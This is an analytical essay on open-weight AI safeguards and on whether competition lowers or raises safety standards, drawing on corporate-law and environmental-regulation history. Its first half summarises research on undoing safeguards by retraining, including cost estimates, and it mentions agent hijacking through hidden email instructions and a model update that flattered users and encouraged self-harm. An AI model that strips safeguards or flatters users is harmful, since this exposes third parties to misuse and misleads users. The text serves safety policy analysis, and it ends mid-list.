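# Do safety standards for open-weight AI models race downward or ratchet upward?

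## Safeguards in models anyone can download

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. People often call these models open source, but most developers withhold the training data and training code, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

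DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all published open-weight models. On common benchmarks, these models trail the strongest closed ones by 3 to 12 months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors. Open weights let a hospital keep its patients' data on its own machines and let outside researchers study a model's inner workings. They also let criminals use a model without being monitored. Developers largely decide for themselves how much protection against misuse to build in, and they do so while competing with one another. Some theories of competition over rules predict a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its standard because others may lower theirs, and all end up worse off than if they had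 kept their standards. Others predict a ratchet, in which standards rise and are then hard to lower.

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to make a model harder to misuse or less likely to cause harm. Much of the protection for a closed model comes from the company running it, which screens what users type, watches for abuse and closes accounts. These service-level safeguards do not come with the weights when someone downloads them. Built-in safeguards do, because they are part of the weights, but the person who downloads the weights can alter them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make this difficult. A model's tamper resistance is how difficult its safeguards are to undo.

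A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

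### Filtering the training data

Before training begins, a developer can remove hazardous material from the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model picks up most of its knowledge from a vast body of text. Filtering also removes some good text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the drawbacks as the expense of screening such large datasets, filtering errors, and damage to the quality of the remaining data. A developer may also not notice a bad filter until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again. The advantage is that the safeguard still works after someone downloads the model. The weights hold no suppressed knowledge to switch back on, so a misuser has to teach the model the missing subject.

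The best-known test of the idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the team compiled a list of telltale terms from some 24,000 documents on hazardous biology and flagged every training document containing at least two of them. The strict filter removed all flagged documents, 8.42% of the pretraining set. A milder filter, used in the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored roughly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

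To avoid testing the models on real weapons knowledge, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Always picking the longest answer was enough to score 46%, so they removed the questions that models could guess and added a version that hides the answer options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder version, and their general knowledge showed no decline.

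The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the relevant biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could take. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to undo those added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

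That is a real advance, but it has gaps. A filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also seems to work much less well for propensities, such as toxic language or willingness to go along with a harmful request, than for knowledge, probably because a propensity does not depend on a few precise facts. The models were small and, by design, not competitive with commercial ones. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. They suspect that the harder part for an attacker would be assembling good training material, since the harmless stand-in they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing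 the safeguard at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether the effect holds as models grow. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing single tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. At the largest size, the token-filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute; for document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The gap widened with scale, which is encouraging, although larger models also needed a smaller share of their original training to catch up again. However, Casper and colleagues cite a finding that filtering was ineffective in a commercial model, gpt-oss, and they suspect that much depends on how a developer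 implements it.

Filtering deprives the developer of the capability too, and other researchers have tried to reduce that loss. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) confined virology, cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects to separate modules of a single network. A developer could keep the whole model for vetted customers and leave the modules out of the public version. With a module removed, the model resisted relearning about as well as a filtered one, and the approach performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. A related technique in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines a subject to removable parameters, and it gave a better trade-off than filtering when some of the training documents were mislabeled.

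*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the largest gain in durability so far. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text and also trained the model against medicine at regular intervals during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, undoing this took over 20 times as much retraining as undoing the filter alone, but the retraining still used only about 0.01% as much text as the original pretraining.

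Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which are specialised biology models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Developers typically publish such models with open weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but largely preserved their other abilities, and this effect was stronger in larger models. However, restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 of computing, even for the largest model they built.

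Bengio and colleagues call data curation the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. The evidence above supports that ranking, but also shows that the protection is modest. A good filter should stop people who lack the data or skill to retrain a model, but it only delays a competent team.

### Refusals and attempts to harden them

After pretraining, a developer trains the model to behave as an assistant, which includes declining harmful requests. Teaching refusals adds little expense because the developer is running this stage of training anyway. The main drawback is that the model also refuses some users' harmless questions.

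Refusals are built into the weights, so they somewhat hinder casual users who don't change the model, but they are weak against anyone willing to modify it. Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight Inkling models, concedes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, thousands of model versions with the guardrails removed are available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Most would-be misusers therefore don't need the skill to remove refusals themselves, because they can download a version that one capable team has modified and posted. Refusals also weaken by accident when a business trains a model further on its own harmless data.

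Developers can try to make the safeguards they add harder to remove. Some use "unlearning", which is training meant to erase a subject the model has learned, and some train the model against simulated tampering. Inventors of these methods often report that they hold up through thousands of examples of hostile retraining. Outside testers have found them less durable. Casper and colleagues put the best verified result at several hundred steps of such retraining, and found that methods which last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. That damage is a serious drawback for a firm that competes on quality, especially when the safeguards delay tampering only moderately.

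Hardening may be useful as a supplement to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues combined their filter with a method that scrambles the model's internal handling of hazardous material. With both in place, the model resisted questions even when it was given the answer, the case in which filtering alone had failed. No combination they tried withstood an attacker who used several approaches at once.

### Testing, filter models and the decision to release

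A developer who expects tampering can make a deliberately unsafe copy of its own model, measure what the copy can do in biology or cyberattacks, and use the results to decide whether to publish the model. Such a test needs computing, specialists and time; Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing. The test adds no safeguard to the weights people download, so it is useful only for deciding whether to release them.

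Developers usually judge the result by marginal risk, the risk a new release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. Thinking Machines ran a test of this kind on Inkling, had four outside organisations run further checks, and released the model because it judged Inkling unlikely to add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but it makes each developer's conclusion depend on what others have already released, and a series of small increases can add up. Such testing remains uncommon. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported it before release. Thinking Machines has since done the same for Inkling.

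Developers can also ship a separate filter model alongside the main one to screen requests and check answers. The filter takes some work to build and adds computing to every exchange. Anyone who downloads it can decline to run it, so it does nothing against a determined misuser. It does catch accidents, and it helps honest businesses that want a safe product and would otherwise have to build their own screening. In their framework, Tse and colleagues treat such filters as a starting point for downstream developers.

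The remaining option is to withhold the weights, temporarily or permanently. Only this option keeps every service-level safeguard working, because the developer can monitor use, revoke access and repair mistakes as long as the weights stay on its own servers. But the firm gives up whatever it hoped to gain by publishing, and users lose the privacy and freedom to adapt that drew them to open weights. As an intermediate step, a developer can offer the model through its own service first, or let customers train a hosted copy that they never download. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, says it released its own GLM-5.3 in stages because of dual-use risks, giving vetted security partners access first, then widening access, and publishing the full weights last. Staging gives defenders time to fix weaknesses, but its protection ends once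 the weights are published.

### Whom a safeguard protects

Safeguards also differ in who benefits from them. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its email and pay its invoices. An attacker can hijack the agent by hiding instructions in an email, and the company bears the loss. The company therefore has a strong reason to prefer a model that resists hijacking, just as it prefers one that does arithmetic correctly. Bengio and colleagues describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of agents, so a developer who solves these problems can expect more customers.

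A refusal to help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, by contrast, protects people who are neither the model's developer nor its users. Economists call this kind of third-party harm an externality, and the price of the model does not reflect it. The user gains nothing from the safeguard and may find it a nuisance, since a security engineer testing her own network wants the same help as an attacker. Neither the developer nor the user has a reason to pay for the safeguard unless law, reputation or conscience provides one.

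Safeguards that protect the customer also need less durability than those that protect third parties. A customer who wants an agent that resists hijacking will not try to remove that resistance, so the safeguard can work without being tamper-resistant. A safeguard for third parties has to hold against the person running the model. Open weights are therefore weakest at the kind of protection buyers are least inclined to pay for. The two kinds overlap somewhat, since a company that offers a chatbot to the public may want refusals for its own sake, but they differ enough that the single term "safety" is a poor guide to what competition will do.

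### Standards, and who is competing

"Standard" is ambiguous too. It can mean a legal rule, such as the EU requirement that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk test them adversarially and report serious incidents, even if the licence is open. It can mean what developers usually do, whether or not the law requires it. Or it can mean the floor, which is the level of protection in the least safeguarded model of a given capability.

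Usual practice, the floor (the weakest safeguards on any available model of a given capability) and legal rules can change separately. If nine out of ten developers start filtering their training data but the tenth publishes an equally capable model without filtering, usual practice improves and the floor does not. A bank choosing a supplier will care about usual practice, but the floor is what matters to someone planning an attack, who can pick any available model. The floor at a given level of capability never rises, because nobody can recall a release. Legal rules may change neither if they don't reach the developer in question. Özcan and colleagues complain that each developer relies on its own judgment to decide when to release weights because there is no shared standard. They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without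 comparable evaluations. Their complaint is about usual practice, and a new statute would address it only if developers complied.

Competition between governments or between developers can weaken safety standards. A country that wants to attract or keep AI companies may offer them lighter rules, and if other countries follow, legal standards weaken. A developer competing for users may drop a refusal that irritates customers, or skip a month of testing to publish before a rival, which weakens its safety practices even if no law changes. The classic theory of the race to the bottom originally described competition between governments, above all American states competing for company charters, and it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

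## The Delaware effect and the race to the bottom

The Delaware effect is the downward pressure on rules that arises when firms can choose their jurisdiction. If a company is chartered in Delaware, American courts apply Delaware law to disputes between its managers and its shareholders, even if its headquarters are in Ohio and its factories are in Texas. To switch to another state's law, a public company needs a shareholder vote and some paperwork, but it doesn't have to move any employees.

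The argument that this pressure produces bad law has four premises. Companies can change their governing law cheaply, without moving their business. A state gains revenue from the companies it charters. Managers decide where to incorporate. The harm from lax rules falls on someone other than the managers, in the original case the shareholders. If all four hold, a state can attract charters by giving managers what they want. A state that refuses loses the revenue and protects nobody, because its companies recharter elsewhere and operate as before. So even legislators who believe in the stricter rule have a reason to drop it.

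### From Brandeis to Cary

Justice Louis Brandeis set out most of this in 1933. Florida had taxed chain stores more heavily than independent shops, and in *Liggett v. Lee* the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an extra charge on chains with stores in more than one county. In part of his dissent, Brandeis explained how corporations had become so powerful. States had once limited how much a corporation could borrow, what business it could do and whether it could own shares in other companies. Brandeis wrote that the leading industrial states still thought these limits desirable but dropped them as futile, because any company could escape them by getting a charter from a smaller state that wanted the fees.

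New Jersey was the main example of what Brandeis called a race "not of diligence but of laxity". In 1892 it expressly allowed companies to incorporate there and do all their business elsewhere. New York repeatedly loosened its own law to keep up, and its governor approved a special charter for General Electric because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. Still, by 1904 the seven largest American trusts all had New Jersey charters.

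New Jersey then tightened its rules alone. In 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson pushed through laws against trusts and holding companies, and incorporations moved to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier code. New Jersey repealed the laws in 1917, after a state commission complained of the lost revenue. But a state could apparently become too lax even for founders who wanted lax rules. According to one of Brandeis's footnotes, Arizona and South Dakota had cut their fees so far that they attracted disreputable companies. Investors became wary of any company chartered there, and founders began to avoid both states.

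The modern debate began with William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000) summarises the case he made in 1974. Of the 1,505 companies then on the New York Stock Exchange, 606 had Delaware charters, and corporate services brought in about a quarter of the state's revenue. Cary argued that a state so dependent on this income had to please managers, and that Delaware's legislature and courts worked together to do so. His evidence was mostly court decisions that he thought had sided with managers against shareholders. If another state offered managers something better, Delaware would match it, in what Cary called a "race for the bottom". He proposed federal minimum standards as a remedy.

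### Investors as a check

Ralph Winter, then a law professor and later a federal judge, replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the stock market. If Delaware law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would then raise money on worse terms than their rivals, which would reduce their profits and lower their share prices further. Eventually someone would buy the company cheaply, move it to a state with better law and replace the managers. Managers who foresaw this would choose a law that investors liked, and states that wanted charters would have to provide one. Winter accepted that managers choose where to incorporate and that states compete for charters, but he concluded that the race goes to the top.

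A 1990 Pennsylvania takeover law provides some evidence for this. The law made it unusually difficult to buy a company against its managers' wishes (a hostile takeover), and share prices of Pennsylvania companies fell. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) reports that institutional investors then pressed managers to opt out of the law, that a majority of the state's publicly traded companies did so, and that hardly any other state passed a similar law.

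Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, accepted part of Winter's reply. In *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992), he argued that competition works tolerably well where managers and shareholders want roughly the same thing, such as quick courts or simple procedures, but fails where a rule moves a lot of value from one group to the other. Takeover law is the clearest case, because a manager may lose a job and a great deal of power in a takeover but loses comparatively little from a slightly lower share price. Winter also relied on takeovers to discipline managers, so a law that blocks takeovers weakens the check on such laws.

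Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law*, tested this by looking at where companies chose to incorporate. They concluded that states which accumulated antitakeover laws did better in the market for charters. Romano answers that Delaware, the most successful state, passed a milder takeover law than many others, and that the harsher laws usually passed because a large local employer feared a takeover and asked its home legislature for help. Bebchuk and colleagues doubt that Delaware is really more moderate than most states, and note that the states with the most extreme laws have not clearly lost companies as a result. I think the market does limit bad takeover law, but fairly loosely.

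Both sides of this dispute are talking about shareholders, who buy into a company voluntarily and can offer less for its shares if they dislike the law that governs it. Romano says explicitly that corporate law has no significant externalities, and that states tend to do too much of something when people elsewhere bear the harm. Bebchuk likewise treated effects on outsiders as a separate reason for competition to fail. Winter's mechanism therefore does little about third-party harm from AI models. A developer's investors might worry about lawsuits or scandal, but they would be concerned only with the part of the harm that reaches the company.

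### Do the states compete at all?

Cary and Winter both assumed that states try hard to attract charters. In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, Kahan and Kamar (2002) found that every state except Delaware stood to gain close to nothing from doing so. They calculated the yearly tax each state would collect from a typical public company that was chartered there but did no business there. Only Delaware and Georgia would collect more than $1,000. If Georgia had attracted 2,000 public companies, a fifth of the national market, it would have made less than $9 million a year. Nevada, supposedly Delaware's main rival, earned about $26,200 a year from its out-of-state public companies.

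Delaware was meanwhile making about $500 million a year. Its specialised business court was a large part of its appeal and cost only about $2 million a year to run. A rival could have copied Delaware's code, hired a respected judge and charged less, yet no state had tried. Kahan and Kamar attribute this partly to Delaware's head start and partly to politics. A modest profit ten years from now doesn't help legislators win elections. Interest groups also resist changes that would attract companies. New York kept a rule making a company's ten largest shareholders personally liable for unpaid wages, although it drove companies to incorporate elsewhere, because unions defended it. Pennsylvania's unions and public interest lawyers blocked a business court that would have sat without juries.

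Romano replies that most states compete defensively. They have little hope of displacing Delaware, but they revise their codes when local companies start leaving for it. She adds that Delaware has to behave well even without a current challenger, because one could appear. Her argument seems right about Delaware, which plainly watches its rivals, but it doesn't explain why the other states pass up easy money.

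Kahan and Kamar also argue that states favour managers more without competition than they would with it, because local managers lobby the legislature and scattered shareholders don't. A lax law can therefore result from ordinary lobbying, even if states aren't competing. Similarly, a government that declines to regulate AI model developers may fear losing them to another country, or the developers may simply have persuaded it. These two causes call for different remedies.

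### What happened to the value of Delaware companies

If Cary was right, a Delaware charter should make a company worth less to its shareholders. Researchers have tested this mainly by watching share prices when a company announces a move, and by comparing companies with and without Delaware charters.

Romano reviews eight studies of the first kind, each of which compared the share price after the announcement with an estimate of what it would have been otherwise. All eight found a gain, averaging 1.28%, though two of the results were only marginally significant. That is sizeable for a change of legal address, since announcements of new investments or products typically move prices by less than 1%. Bebchuk and colleagues object that companies often change state when they are doing well or as part of a larger plan, so investors may be reacting to that instead. Romano had tested for this in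 an earlier study that grouped the moves by the plans behind them, and found no significant difference between the groups.

The best-known comparison is *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value* (2001), by the legal scholar Robert Daines. Daines used Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, and adjusted for size, industry, profitability and other traits. From 1981 to 1996, Delaware companies had a Q about 5% higher than similar companies incorporated elsewhere, and the gap was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 years. Delaware companies were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which may be why investors valued them more.

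Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, extended the method to later years and found a much weaker result. The "effect" in that title is the premium on Delaware shares, nearly the reverse of the Delaware effect discussed here. An earlier version of the paper put the premium at 2 to 3% for 1991 to 1996, with nothing significant afterwards. In the published version, only small companies had a premium even in the early period. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, had none in any year from 1991 to 2002. Subramanian suggests that Delaware's courts may have made takeovers easier to resist in the mid-1990s, which would have removed one of the state's advantages for shareholders.

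Most later work adds to the doubt that the choice of state matters much to investors. A team writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2015), a Columbia Law School site, tested this with mergers, because a company bought by a firm from another state in effect changes its law. The team found that Delaware law neither added nor subtracted value. Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, studied Nevada, whose law is much more protective of directors and officers, and found no convincing evidence that incorporating there hurts share prices. Sanga, who traced more than 22,000 public companies from 1930 to 2010, found that companies respond more to each other's choices than to changes in the law. If so, a state can keep its lead for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its rules.

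This evidence counts against Cary's strong claim that Delaware was steadily stripping shareholders of value, but it supports Winter less than it seems to. Bebchuk and colleagues point out that these studies all compare Delaware with other American states, which are in the same competition. Delaware could be the best of fifty states that competition has made worse. To rule that out, we would need to know what corporate law would look like without the competition, and we can't learn that from share prices.

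### Delaware in 2025

Events since 2024 seem to fit Cary's account better than those of the preceding decades. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion, and that June Tesla's shareholders voted to move its incorporation to Texas. (Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.) Other companies with powerful founders or controlling shareholders, including Dropbox, left Delaware or said they might. In March 2025 Delaware changed its law to protect most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder from challenge if either an independent committee or the outside shareholders approve them. Courts had often required both. The law also narrowed the internal records that shareholders can demand. Two months later Texas went further and let companies bar shareholders with less than 3% of the stock from suing on the company's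 behalf.

All four premises seem to hold here. The companies could leave without physically moving, the state had a lot of revenue at stake, insiders were making the decision, and outside shareholders lost some of their protection. The usual check was also weaker than Winter supposed, because a controlling shareholder can often win the vote on reincorporating elsewhere and has little to fear from a hostile bidder. Defenders of the new law, however, say that Delaware's courts had become unpredictable and too generous to shareholders' lawyers. If so, the legislature was fixing a real defect. Lipton (2025) argues instead that Delaware law is becoming politicised because of tensions within the idea that companies exist to serve shareholders. She reports that some commentators fear companies will sort themselves among states whose politics they prefer, which would divide the market without necessarily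 pushing every state in the same direction.

I don't put much weight on the departures themselves, since most large public companies still have Delaware charters. The speed of the response matters more, because the threat to leave was enough to change the dominant state's law within a few months, when no more than a handful of companies had left.

### Pollution, where a firm has to move

A company that wants weaker pollution rules has to move its factory, not just file papers, and the state it moves to gains jobs and tax revenue along with the pollution. Competition for AI developers is closer to this than to competition for company registrations, in that host governments want research jobs and data centres far more than registration fees.

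The economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab (1988) showed that such competition need not lower standards. They imagined many small towns competing for investment, each choosing a tax on capital and a limit on local pollution. In a simplified version, let f(k, a) be a town's output per worker, where k is capital per worker and a is the pollution the town allows. Investors need to earn the national rate of return, r, after paying the local tax, t. They keep investing until the output from one more unit of capital, written f_k, equals r + t. The residents keep whatever is left after paying the investors:

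c = f(k, a) − rk

One more unit of capital raises the residents' income by f_k − r, which equals the tax, t. As long as t is above zero, they can gain by lowering it to attract more capital, so they end up with no tax. Allowing a little more pollution then raises their income only by f_a, the output that the pollution itself adds. They allow more until that gain equals what they would pay to avoid the extra pollution. The standard the town chooses is also the best one for the country as a whole.

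The result changes if the town has to tax capital, for instance to fund its schools. Allowing more pollution then attracts capital that also pays tax, which is worth an extra t × (dk/da) to the town. Residents accept too much pollution because they count this as a gain, even though the capital and its tax revenue have only moved from another town. Oates and Schwab also found departures from the good outcome when officials try to enlarge their own budgets, or when residents disagree because only some of them earn wages. In the main model, pollution stays within the town, but if it crosses the border, residents no longer suffer all the harm from what they allow.

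Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, used this model in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992) to attack a standard justification for federal environmental law. He argued that states competing for industry are like firms competing for customers, and that nobody had shown why this competition would make their citizens worse off. Even if there were a race, he argued, federal minimum standards for pollution might not help, because states could compete through lower taxes or weaker worker protection instead. To stop that, the federal government would have to take over nearly everything states do. He accepted that pollution crossing state lines justifies federal rules, but treated it as a separate problem.

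Daniel Esty (1996) challenged the assumptions, arguing that real states are often few and large enough to act strategically, and that their officials may not represent residents well. Kirsten Engel (1997) made a similar case and added a survey in which state officials said fear of losing industry affected their environmental decisions. Revesz replied that strategic models can produce standards that are too strict as easily as too lax, since a state may also want to keep dirty industry out. This is a fair reply to the claim that competition must lower standards, but it means giving up the claim that competition generally sets them at the right level.

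Revesz's concession matters more for AI than his main argument does. A government that lets a developer publish a dangerous model gets the investment, but the harm can fall on people anywhere, which makes it much more like pollution drifting over a border than like the local smoke in Oates and Schwab's towns.

### Looking for states that undercut each other

Neighbouring states could have similar rules because they are racing to the bottom or because they are raising their standards to match each other. The better test of a downward race is whether a state relaxes its rules when its rivals are laxer but leaves them unchanged when its rivals are stricter.

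David Konisky (2007) applied this test to how vigorously American states enforced federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. States responded to their economic competitors' enforcement, but not mainly in the downward direction that the theory predicts. Neal Woods (2006) ran a similar test on enforcement of surface-mining rules and did find the downward pattern, with states adjusting to their competitors when their own enforcement was stricter. Mining may be a special case, since coal companies in neighbouring states sell much the same product and compete closely on cost.

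Both studies looked at enforcement because federal law already set many of the written standards. That focus makes them useful for AI, where a government could keep a demanding statute and quietly not enforce it. But they don't show what the states would have done without a federal minimum, and no world government sets a minimum for AI.

### Standards that never rise

Competition can also keep standards low in a way that tests of this kind can miss. Gareth Porter (1999) argued that the usual problem in rapidly industrialising countries is being "stuck at the bottom". These countries began with weak environmental standards or weak enforcement, and each was reluctant to tighten them for fear that its exporters would lose business to a neighbour. Competition did harm by preventing improvement, but anyone looking for a decline would have found none because no government had lowered its standards.

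This version of the argument needs less evidence of bad behaviour but is harder to prove. To show that a country is stuck, one has to show that it would have raised its standards if its rivals had too. Weak rules alone are not enough, because a country might also have them because it is poor or its voters care more about other things. It would help to have evidence that officials dropped a proposal after industry threatened to leave, or that several countries tightened their rules together after each had refused to do so alone.

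Porter's version probably describes governments and open-weight models better than Cary's does. Few governments have ever required developers to build safeguards into weights before publishing them, so there is not much law to repeal. If competition between countries is holding standards down, we should expect to see it mostly in bills that fail, deadlines that slip and rules that exempt open models. (The pull that a large, strict market can exert in the other direction is the subject of the next section.)

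The downward argument between governments goes through when:

- firms can escape a rule at low cost, either on paper or by moving, and still reach the same customers;
- governments gain enough from attracting or keeping those firms that their officials act on it;
- the people who choose the jurisdiction benefit from laxer rules;
- the people who bear the cost can't make the firm or the government pay for it, whether through prices, votes or lawsuits;
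- governments follow their rivals down more readily than up, or refuse to raise a low standard alone;
- no higher authority or agreement sets a minimum that they all have to meet.

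## The California effect and trading up

A company can avoid a state's corporate law by incorporating in another state, but it can avoid the state's product rules only by not selling there. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, built a theory on this difference in *Trading Up* (1995). When a large market sets strict rules, foreign companies meet them to sell there, and some of those companies then want the same rules at home. Vogel called this upward pressure the California effect because other states and countries had copied California's limits on car exhaust. He accepted that trade can also push standards down, but thought the upward pressure had usually been stronger, especially for product rules.

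### How exporters come to favour stricter rules

California began controlling car pollution in 1957, about a decade before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress took over the regulation of new cars' emissions to spare manufacturers a patchwork of state rules, but it let California apply for waivers to set stricter limits. In 1977 it let other states choose between the federal limits and California's. A state that chooses California's must copy them exactly, so manufacturers never face more than two sets of rules. Each state that does so enlarges the market for cars that meet the stricter limits. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. States following them accounted for about 40% of newly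 registered cars and light trucks.

For a carmaker, losing a market of that size costs far more than redesigning an engine. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) explains why a manufacturer that has already redesigned its engine may lobby its own government for a similar rule. Such a rule would let it build one version for both markets and make the parts in larger batches, which lowers the cost of each. It would also raise costs for local rivals that have never exported and don't yet have the technology. The exporter often can't get these benefits just by selling the cleaner car at home, because the car costs more to build and rivals would undercut it. Its engine may also need cleaner petrol than local refineries will supply unless the law requires it.

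Germany went through these steps in the 1980s. Its voters were worried about acid rain, and its government wanted the European Community, the EU's predecessor, to tighten its exhaust limits. German carmakers had less reason to object than most, because they exported heavily to the United States and already made cars that met American limits. Tighter European rules gave them at least a temporary advantage over some European competitors. The Community moved its limits closer to American levels, and most developing countries that have since adopted strict limits have copied Europe's.

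Many voters in both places already wanted cleaner air. Trade made it easier for their governments to act by leading part of the industry to support stricter standards.

### Why the standards held, and how Congress removed them

This process can work as a ratchet. In 1988 California required cars to carry equipment that detects faults in their emission controls, and Congress required it nationwide two years later. Once the federal government catches up, California can ask for a waiver to go further. Repealing a standard is harder, because companies that have already paid to comply wouldn't get their money back and would lose their advantage over those that haven't.

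The first Trump administration tested the California effect in 2019, when it withdrew the parts of a waiver that let California limit greenhouse gases from cars and require manufacturers to sell some zero-emission vehicles. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep cutting emissions anyway. They had already invested in updating their car models and saw growing demand for electric cars. They may also have guessed that a later president would restore the waiver, as the Biden administration did in 2022.

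California's newer rules required 35% of each manufacturer's new cars to be zero-emission in the 2026 model year and would have ended sales of petrol-only cars by 2035. LAist reported that only about 25% of new cars sold in the state were electric at the time. General Motors, Toyota and other manufacturers lobbied heavily against the rules, according to Reuters' *US Senate votes to block California 2035 electric vehicle rules* (2025). The industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said in its *Automaker Statement on Senate Repeal of California Gas Vehicle Ban* (2025) that the sales targets had never been achievable.

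Vogel's theory helps to explain why the industry was less divided this time. An exhaust limit applies to a car's design, so a company can design one car that meets it and sell that car everywhere. Meeting a sales quota depends on how many drivers in each state choose an electric car, and a company can fill California's quota while still selling petrol cars in Texas. Unless it makes only electric cars, as Tesla does, it has little reason to want a quota in Texas as well. A company that is missing the quota wants it removed. Oil companies had opposed the waivers all along because cleaner cars burn less fuel, and carmakers' investments gave them no reason to stop.

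In February 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relabelled three of California's waivers as federal rules. This opened the way for Congress to cancel them under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress overturn new agency rules quickly and prevents a minority of senators from blocking the vote. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian both concluded that waivers aren't rules. Congress cancelled them anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June 2025. The Act also forbids an agency to reissue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The repeal is therefore a downward ratchet, since a future president can't simply restore these waivers as Biden restored the earlier one.

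California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the repeal. At a hearing in February 2026, a judge seemed open to dismissing at least some of their claims, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*. The Climate Litigation Database's docket for *California v. United States* runs to July 2026 and lists no ruling on whether the repeal was lawful.

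The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 and another two in July. The six include the 2009 waiver behind California's first greenhouse gas limits. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that if the administration succeeded, California would be barred indefinitely from regulating car exhaust. On 2 September, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to withdraw its relabelling of the four sent in June. A week later, California asked for an explicit order covering the two sent in July, according to *Calif. Seeks Injunction For 2 Later-Filed EPA Reclassifications In CAA Waiver Suit* (Mealey's, 2026). The administration appealed Howell's ruling on 15 September, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*.

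Howell's order does not restore the three cancelled waivers. UCLA environmental law professor Ann Carlson points out in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers* that courts may be more reluctant to overturn an act of Congress than an agency's decision.

California's influence over carmakers thus depended on federal permission. Foreign countries that wrote similar exhaust limits into their own law don't need that permission, so their limits can outlast the repeal.

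### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, studied why EU rules so often shape products sold elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), an article that she later expanded into a book, she distinguished two routes. In the de facto effect, companies apply an EU rule to everything they sell because one version is cheaper than several. In the de jure effect, foreign governments copy the rule into law, sometimes because companies that already comply ask them to, as in Vogel's account. The de facto effect has five conditions:

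- The market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
- The government has regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- It wants stricter rules than other governments do. A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too, so a lax rule doesn't spread in this way.
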